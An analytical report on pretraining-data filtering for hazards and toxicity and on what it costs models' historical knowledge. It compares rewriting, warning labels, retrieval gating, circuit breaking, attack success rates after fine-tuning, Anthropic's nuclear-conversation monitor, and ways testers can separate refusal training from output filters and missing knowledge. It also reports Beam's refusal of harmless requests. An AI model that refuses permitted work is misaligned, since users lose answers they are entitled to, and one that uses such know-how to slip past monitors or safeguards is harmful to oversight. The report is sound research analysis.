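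Nothing leaves the corpus, so the model can learn from the whole judgment. The researchers' way of choosing sentences is also promising. They scored each sentence by whether it was closer in meaning to text about manipulating organisms or to text about clinical care, which resembles the difference between making a nerve agent and treating its victims. A developer could add historical narrative to the harmless reference text. But the method offers no protection once the weights are public, so it can't replace filtering for open-weight models.

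In *Safety Pretraining*, Pratyush Maini and colleagues used a marker differently, inserting it at a random 5 percent of positions in harmful training text. When the trained model writes, a search procedure considers several possible continuations at each step and discards the half most likely to lead to the marker. Combined with their other measures, this cut the success rate of attacks to about 8 percent. The search could also steer the model away from writing frankly about a massacre, even if it has learned exactly what happened, because a frank sentence may resemble the marked text more than a vague one does.

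Arnett and colleagues wanted to make old books and newspapers safer to train on while preserving their historical character. The total of the five harm scores from their classifier, Celadon, determines what happens to each text:

| Scores | Treatment |
|---|---|
| Total of 0 to 3, with no single score of 3 | Keep the text as it is |
| Total of 4 to 6, or a single 3 and nothing else | Keep the text and add a content warning |
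| Total of 7 or more | Have a language model check the text and rewrite it if it is toxic |

These thresholds are lenient because both Celadon and the model that labelled its training data can be oversensitive. Human annotators gave a 3 for racial bias to the Virginia newspaper column that mocked a Black candidate for Congress. If Celadon gave it the same score and detected no other toxicity, the column would keep its wording and have a warning added.

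The scheme therefore keeps much of the period's ordinary racism as evidence. But it would rewrite a text that combined racial and religious hatred with calls for violence, and historians need such texts to study how a genocide was incited.

Llama 3.1 writes the warnings in the language of the original text. They are much like an editor's note at the top of a reprinted source. The model receives definitions of the five kinds of harm but not Celadon's scores, which might bias it. Each warning must explain why the text may be harmful, on cultural, ethical, legal or moral grounds, or else state that it is harmless.

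A model trained on hundreds of thousands of old texts with such notes attached may learn to add modern moral commentary whenever someone asks about the nineteenth century. Arnett and colleagues did not train a model to test this. Adding a warning to weapons instructions does not help, because the model still learns the instructions.

### Rewriting the source

For the third tier, Arnett and colleagues instruct Llama to remove all toxicity while staying as close as possible to the original's style, tone, context and word choice. If a text contains only hatred, Llama rewrites all of it "in an anti-toxic manner".

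Maini and colleagues rewrote text more freely and on a much larger scale. They scored web pages from 0 (safe) to 5 and had a language model turn those scoring 1 to 3 into educational text, in formats such as lectures and podcasts. They turned the worst pages into examples of refusing a harmful request, and then into moral lessons. They aimed to preserve historical facts, but one of their own examples loses a great deal.

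The original is a web page showing a postcard of the 1920 lynchings in Duluth, Minnesota. Its caption says that two of the Black victims are still hanging and the third is on the ground, and that such postcards were popular souvenirs in the United States. The rewrite is a conversation in which a child asks a parent about an old postcard. The parent explains that some people "did very hurtful things to others" and mentions racism and a lack of understanding. The part printed in the paper omits the place, the year, the number of victims, their race and the souvenir trade. The child also says that the people were hanging from trees, but the caption doesn't mention trees.

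Unlike the caption, the conversation gives a reason for lynching. But a model trained on the conversation would learn little about what happened in Duluth or about the public that bought pictures of it.

Maini and colleagues compared 1.7-billion-parameter models trained on different versions of the data. They tested attacks on them after further harmless training in mathematics, which can weaken a model's safeguards. TriviaQA is a test of general factual knowledge.

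| Training data | Successful attacks | TriviaQA | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| All the original text | 38.8% | 35.2% | 27.4% |
| Only the safest text | 43.8% | 34.6% | 27.1% |
| Safest text plus rewritten text | 33.6% | 33.0% | 28.7% |

Deleting the unsafe text made the model easier to attack, and adding the rewritten text made it harder to attack than the original model. The TriviaQA score was lowest with the rewritten text, though the differences are small, and the MMLU scores are too close to guessing to be much help. These results show no sign that rewriting preserved facts that deletion would have lost.

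Rewriting racist newspaper columns as respectful ones distorts the evidence of past attitudes more than deleting them does. Suppose a corpus has 100 newspaper columns about Black politicians, and 40 of them are contemptuous. Deleting the 40 leaves 60 genuine columns that give a false impression of a respectful press. Rewriting the 40 in the style of the period gives the model the same false impression with more support, because it now sees 100 respectful columns, 40 of which no newspaper ever printed.

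Rewriting a document may preserve evidence of events better than deleting it. A rewritten version of the Virginia column could still report the candidate's campaign and a Black officer's posting to Haiti, both of which could be lost if the column were deleted.

Much of the falsification comes from imitating the original. The conversation about the postcard drops most of the facts, but nobody would mistake it for a document from 1920. A short modern summary would avoid both the falsification and the loss of facts if it gave the newspaper's date and said, without repeating the abuse, that the column mocked the candidate and used a slur.

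The same approach could replace the hazardous passage in the judgment with one sentence stating that the court found the defendants had made the weapon themselves. For a weapons filter, this is probably the best way to treat a mixed document, since it removes the instructions and keeps the finding. Someone would have to check samples of the summaries against the originals, because a rewriting model can add details that weren't there, like the trees.

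### Supplying the missing text when someone asks

O'Brien and colleagues consider their filtered models' ability to use supplied text a weakness in open-weight models, because anyone can supply the text. For models that stay on a company's servers, they suggest controlling access by keeping dual-use text in a database that the model may consult only for trusted users. A historian of a state weapons program could then ask about a withheld judgment, and the model would read it before answering.

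This could conflict with other safeguards. O'Brien and colleagues also tested circuit breaking, a form of later training that disrupts a model's internal processing of hazardous subjects. Models with both filtering and circuit breaking tended not to answer correctly even when the prompt included a passage containing the answer. This improves security, but it would also stop the historian's model from using the judgment.

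The test was also easier than historical research because each question came with a scientific abstract that made the answer trivial to find, whereas a historian often has several accounts that disagree. If a user supplies a post claiming that the courts framed Aum Shinrikyo, a model that has never learned about the trial evidence has little basis for disputing the claim. Supplying the court's judgment as well would help, but the user would have to know that it was needed.

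Text supplied in a conversation is even less help in giving a model a sense of proportion. During training, each document changes the model slightly, and over many documents it learns which events were important, what usually caused them and which claims were disputed. This knowledge influences its answers even to questions that never mention the filtered subject. Supplied text affects only the conversation it appears in, and usually only the question it was meant for.

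A filtered model asked for a short history of Japan in the 1990s may leave out the sarin attack on the Tokyo subway, because nothing in the request prompts the system to retrieve documents about it. If the user supplies ten documents about the attack, the model may make it the main event of the decade. Ten documents on one event can't give the model the broad knowledge of the decade, including the attack, that it needs to judge how much space the attack deserves.

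A second model trained on the full record would serve a trusted historian better. Localization can produce one from the same training run, because the developer can save a copy before deleting the reserved part. With Shilov and colleagues' usual settings, this copy was poor at biology, with a compute penalty of 85 percent. Looser settings reduced the copy's penalty to 30 percent, while the public version still had a penalty of 88 percent after the deletion. Rathi and Radford suggest that a developer could also train a filtered model further on the withheld text at reasonable cost. Either approach could give approved researchers a model with more complete knowledge, but students, journalists and everyone else would still use the filtered one.

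## What released models and their makers' reports show

Most experiments on hazard filtering use small models built for research. For widely used models, the main source of information is the developer's report, and the survey of 55 such reports found that many cover harm filtering in a sentence or two. The companies discussed here published results on weapons, hacking and general knowledge, but none published a comparison showing how a hazard filter affected a model's knowledge of history, law or news.

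### Targets without amounts

OpenAI released two open-weight models, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, in August 2025. According to the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), OpenAI filtered the pretraining data for harmful content, especially hazardous biosecurity knowledge, and reused the CBRN filters from GPT-4o. OpenAI did not report what share of the text these filters removed.

GPT-4o's own filters were broader, targeting violence and hateful content as well as CBRN material, according to OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (2024). Their effect on the model's understanding of history depends on what OpenAI counted as violence. Most histories of the Rwandan genocide would pass a filter for incitement, but many would fail one for descriptions of killing.

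The larger gpt-oss model answered 90 percent of MMLU correctly at its highest reasoning setting, but OpenAI reported only the total score. The roughly 1,400 questions it missed could in principle include all 606 questions in the three high school history tests. On SimpleQA, a set of about 4,000 short factual questions, it scored 16.8 percent without web access, compared with 23.4 percent for OpenAI's o4-mini. OpenAI attributes the difference to the model's smaller size. Size probably explains most of it, but the total score isn't enough to tell whether the filter also contributed.

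The only amount available is for a separate measure. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) reports that OpenAI also roughly halved several biology datasets for gpt-oss. The model still scored about as well on biology as o4-mini, which did not have the same cut. This fits the earlier estimate that removing half the documents on a fact lowers scores by only about three points. Removing documents evenly across a subject may therefore do little harm to a model's understanding of history, but it also seems to have done little for safety. The two models differ in too many other ways for this to be a controlled test.

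Reflection removed duplicates, personal data and "not safe for work" content from the training data for Beam, its open-weight model from November 2026. The *Beam Model Technical Report* does not state how much the safety filtering removed. Reflection plans to add filters for specific harms later. The company's safety tests cover weapons, hacking, loss of control, child safety and attempts to hijack the model, but not history.

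O'Brien and colleagues also list Google (for its Gemma 3 models) and Anthropic among the developers that report filtering. Chen and colleagues' experiment at Anthropic did not test the model's understanding of history.

### Kimi K3.1 Pro

The most informative disclosure comes from Moonshot AI, a Chinese company that released Kimi K3.1 Pro in October 2026. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company removed material related to cyberattacks from the training data because it did not want to extend what freely available models can do. On Moonshot's own test of exploiting real software flaws, the released model solved 81 percent of the tasks, compared with 90.5 percent for a version trained with that material included and 33.3 percent for the previous model, Kimi K3.

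The cuts doubled the share of tasks the model failed, from 9.5 to 19 percent, but took away only about a sixth of its gain over Kimi K3. Its score rose by 48 points and would have risen by 57 without the cuts.

This was only partly pretraining filtering. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the model as Kimi K3 trained much further. According to Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, Moonshot traced the hacking ability to security-related text in the general midtraining data and to security tasks in reinforcement learning, a later stage in which a model attempts tasks and learns from its successes. The company removed security data from both stages and kept the general coding tasks. It did not disclose how much it removed, or how much of the 9.5-point difference came from each stage.

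Kimi K3 should therefore have kept most of what it had already learned about famous intrusions. The reinforcement learning tasks probably contained little history, but the midtraining text is a bigger concern because "security-related" could include indictments, victims' accounts and journalism as well as technical guides.

Moonshot's published results don't show whether removing security data affected the model's understanding of history. The main chart covers 14 tests of coding, science and knowledge work. Moonshot also reports that the share of false claims on a difficult in-house test fell from 23.4 percent with Kimi K3 to 8.3 percent with the new model, but this doesn't compare the new model with the version that kept the security data.

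Moonshot trained both versions, so it could easily find out by asking each a few hundred questions about events such as the 2017 WannaCry attack, including how it affected British hospitals, which country governments blamed and whom US prosecutors charged. Outsiders can download only the released version, whose weights became public in early November, according to TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026). Maier suggests asking other developers for the same with-and-without comparison on hacking, and they could add questions about history with very little extra effort.

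### Where filtering works best

Bengio and colleagues conclude in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* that filtering seems to limit harmful abilities better when it covers a broad domain of knowledge than when it targets a narrower behavior. A November 2025 update, *International AI Safety Report 2025*, similarly distinguishes complex abilities, such as helping to develop a weapon, from simple ones, such as writing offensive text. Casper and colleagues add that filtering niche scientific topics has not produced durable safeguards either.

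Kimi K3.1 Pro loosely fits this pattern, since Moonshot removed the security data but kept the rest of the coding data, and the model was still good at hacking. Developers also have a commercial reason to keep such cuts narrow. The November 2025 update notes that customers value strong coding skills, which are also useful to attackers.

A narrow filter would spare most history but may not work, while a filter that covers all of virology is more likely to work but also more likely to remove histories of epidemics. However, a developer could remove technical papers across a whole field and keep nontechnical writing about it, such as memoirs and court judgments. The evidence for broad filtering comes from tests of scientific knowledge, and nothing in it suggests that this nontechnical writing needs to be removed too.

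The case for filtering hate and extremism looks weaker, because filtering does less good there and classifiers make more mistakes. Bengio and colleagues' point that harmfulness depends on context applies most strongly to this material. They also list the web's many languages and cultural bias in content moderation among the obstacles to filtering.

### Refusal, output filters and ignorance

Bengio and colleagues found that developers vary widely in how much they disclose about their safeguards, so outsiders often have only the finished model to examine. Without an unfiltered counterpart, like the one in the Deep Ignorance experiments, it is weak evidence. An evasive answer about the Tokyo subway attack also has at least three possible causes:

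- The model knows the answer, but its developer trained it to refuse questions that sound dangerous.
- The model wrote a good answer, and a separate filter blocked it.
- The model never learned the facts.

Beam is an example of the first cause. On Reflection's own test, the finished model complied with 81.5 percent of harmless requests and refused or sidestepped the rest. Reflection also reports how this rate changed during training, and working backward from the final figure gives about 83 percent before reinforcement learning for safety and 74 percent after it. The rate recovered when Reflection merged this safety-trained model with another version trained for other skills. Both versions came from the same pretrained model, so a filter on the pretraining data can't explain these changes.

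Political censorship can work in the same way. CAISI, a US government center that tests AI models, found that Moonshot's earlier Kimi K2 Thinking was highly censored in Chinese but relatively uncensored in English, Spanish and Arabic. The model can apparently provide in English much of the information it leaves out in Chinese. Some of its evasive answers in Chinese could still come from missing knowledge, because facts learned in one language often carry over poorly to another.

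### The nuclear classifier

Anthropic had a problem with news while monitoring conversations with its Claude models. It had worked with the US National Nuclear Security Administration on a classifier that separates worrying conversations about nuclear weapons from harmless ones about energy, medicine or policy. On hundreds of invented prompts, the classifier caught 94.8 percent of the worrying ones and flagged none of the harmless ones.

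That result does not rule out a low rate of false alarms. The classifier labelled 96.2 percent of all the prompts correctly, which implies that only about 27 percent of them were harmless, or about 108 if there were 400 prompts. A classifier that wrongly flagged 2 percent of harmless prompts would still have about a one in nine chance of flagging none of those 108.

Anthropic then ran the classifier on a share of real conversations. When events in the Middle East drew attention to nuclear weapons, the classifier flagged some conversations in which people were only discussing the news. A second tool, which summarizes several flagged conversations together, had enough context to identify these as harmless.

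Anthropic describes the classifier as a monitor, so these users may well have received their answers. If a company used a similar classifier to block answers, people asking about the day's news would get no answer, even though the model could have given one. A tester who saw only that no answer came might conclude that the company had filtered nuclear history out of the training data.

Pretraining filters could borrow Anthropic's remedy. A page about a nuclear test may look alarming on its own, but a filter that also processed other pages from the same website could identify it as part of a newspaper. The filter would still need to check each page for instructions, since a reputable site can publish those too.

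### How a tester could tell them apart

Open-weight models make the causes easier to separate, because a tester can run them without the company's output filter. It helps even more if the developer has released the *base model*, which is the model after pretraining but before it learns to act as an assistant or to refuse. These are the patterns to look for when the tester asks a simple historical question:

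| Cause | Company's app | Same model on the tester's computer | Base model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output filter | No answer | Correct answer | Correct answer |
| Refusal training | Refusal | Refusal | Correct answer |
| Missing knowledge | Wrong or vague answer | Wrong or vague answer | Wrong or vague answer |

A base model continues text, so asking it a question may not work well. The tester could instead give it the start of a sentence, such as "The leader of the cult that attacked the Tokyo subway in 1995 was", and compare the probability the model assigns to Shoko Asahara's name with those it assigns to other names.

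With a closed model, testers have to rely more on the wording of their questions to tell missing knowledge from refusal. "How did the cult carry out the sarin attack?" may prompt a refusal. A tester can get at a related fact without mentioning a weapon by asking, "Which leader of a Japanese religious group did Japan execute in 2018?" If the model answers the second question but refuses the first, it has learned at least part of the history. The tester can also supply a news report and ask about it. A model that lacked the facts should then be able to answer, while one trained to avoid the subject may still refuse.

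When gpt-oss-120b doesn't know something, it usually guesses. On SimpleQA, it answered 16.8 percent of the questions correctly and 78.2 percent incorrectly, leaving only 5 percent unanswered. On a similar test about people, it left about 21 percent unanswered. If it declined to answer most questions about the subway attack, refusal training would therefore be a more likely cause than ignorance.

A hazard filter is only one possible reason a model lacks a fact. The model may be too small to remember it, or a quality filter may have removed the pages that stated it. Testing the model on a comparable event can help narrow down the reason. The Kobe earthquake struck Japan in 1995, the same year as the Tokyo subway attack, and newspapers covered the earthquake heavily. If gpt-oss could describe the earthquake in detail but knew almost nothing about the attack, its CBRN filter would be the likely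 cause, though not a proven one.
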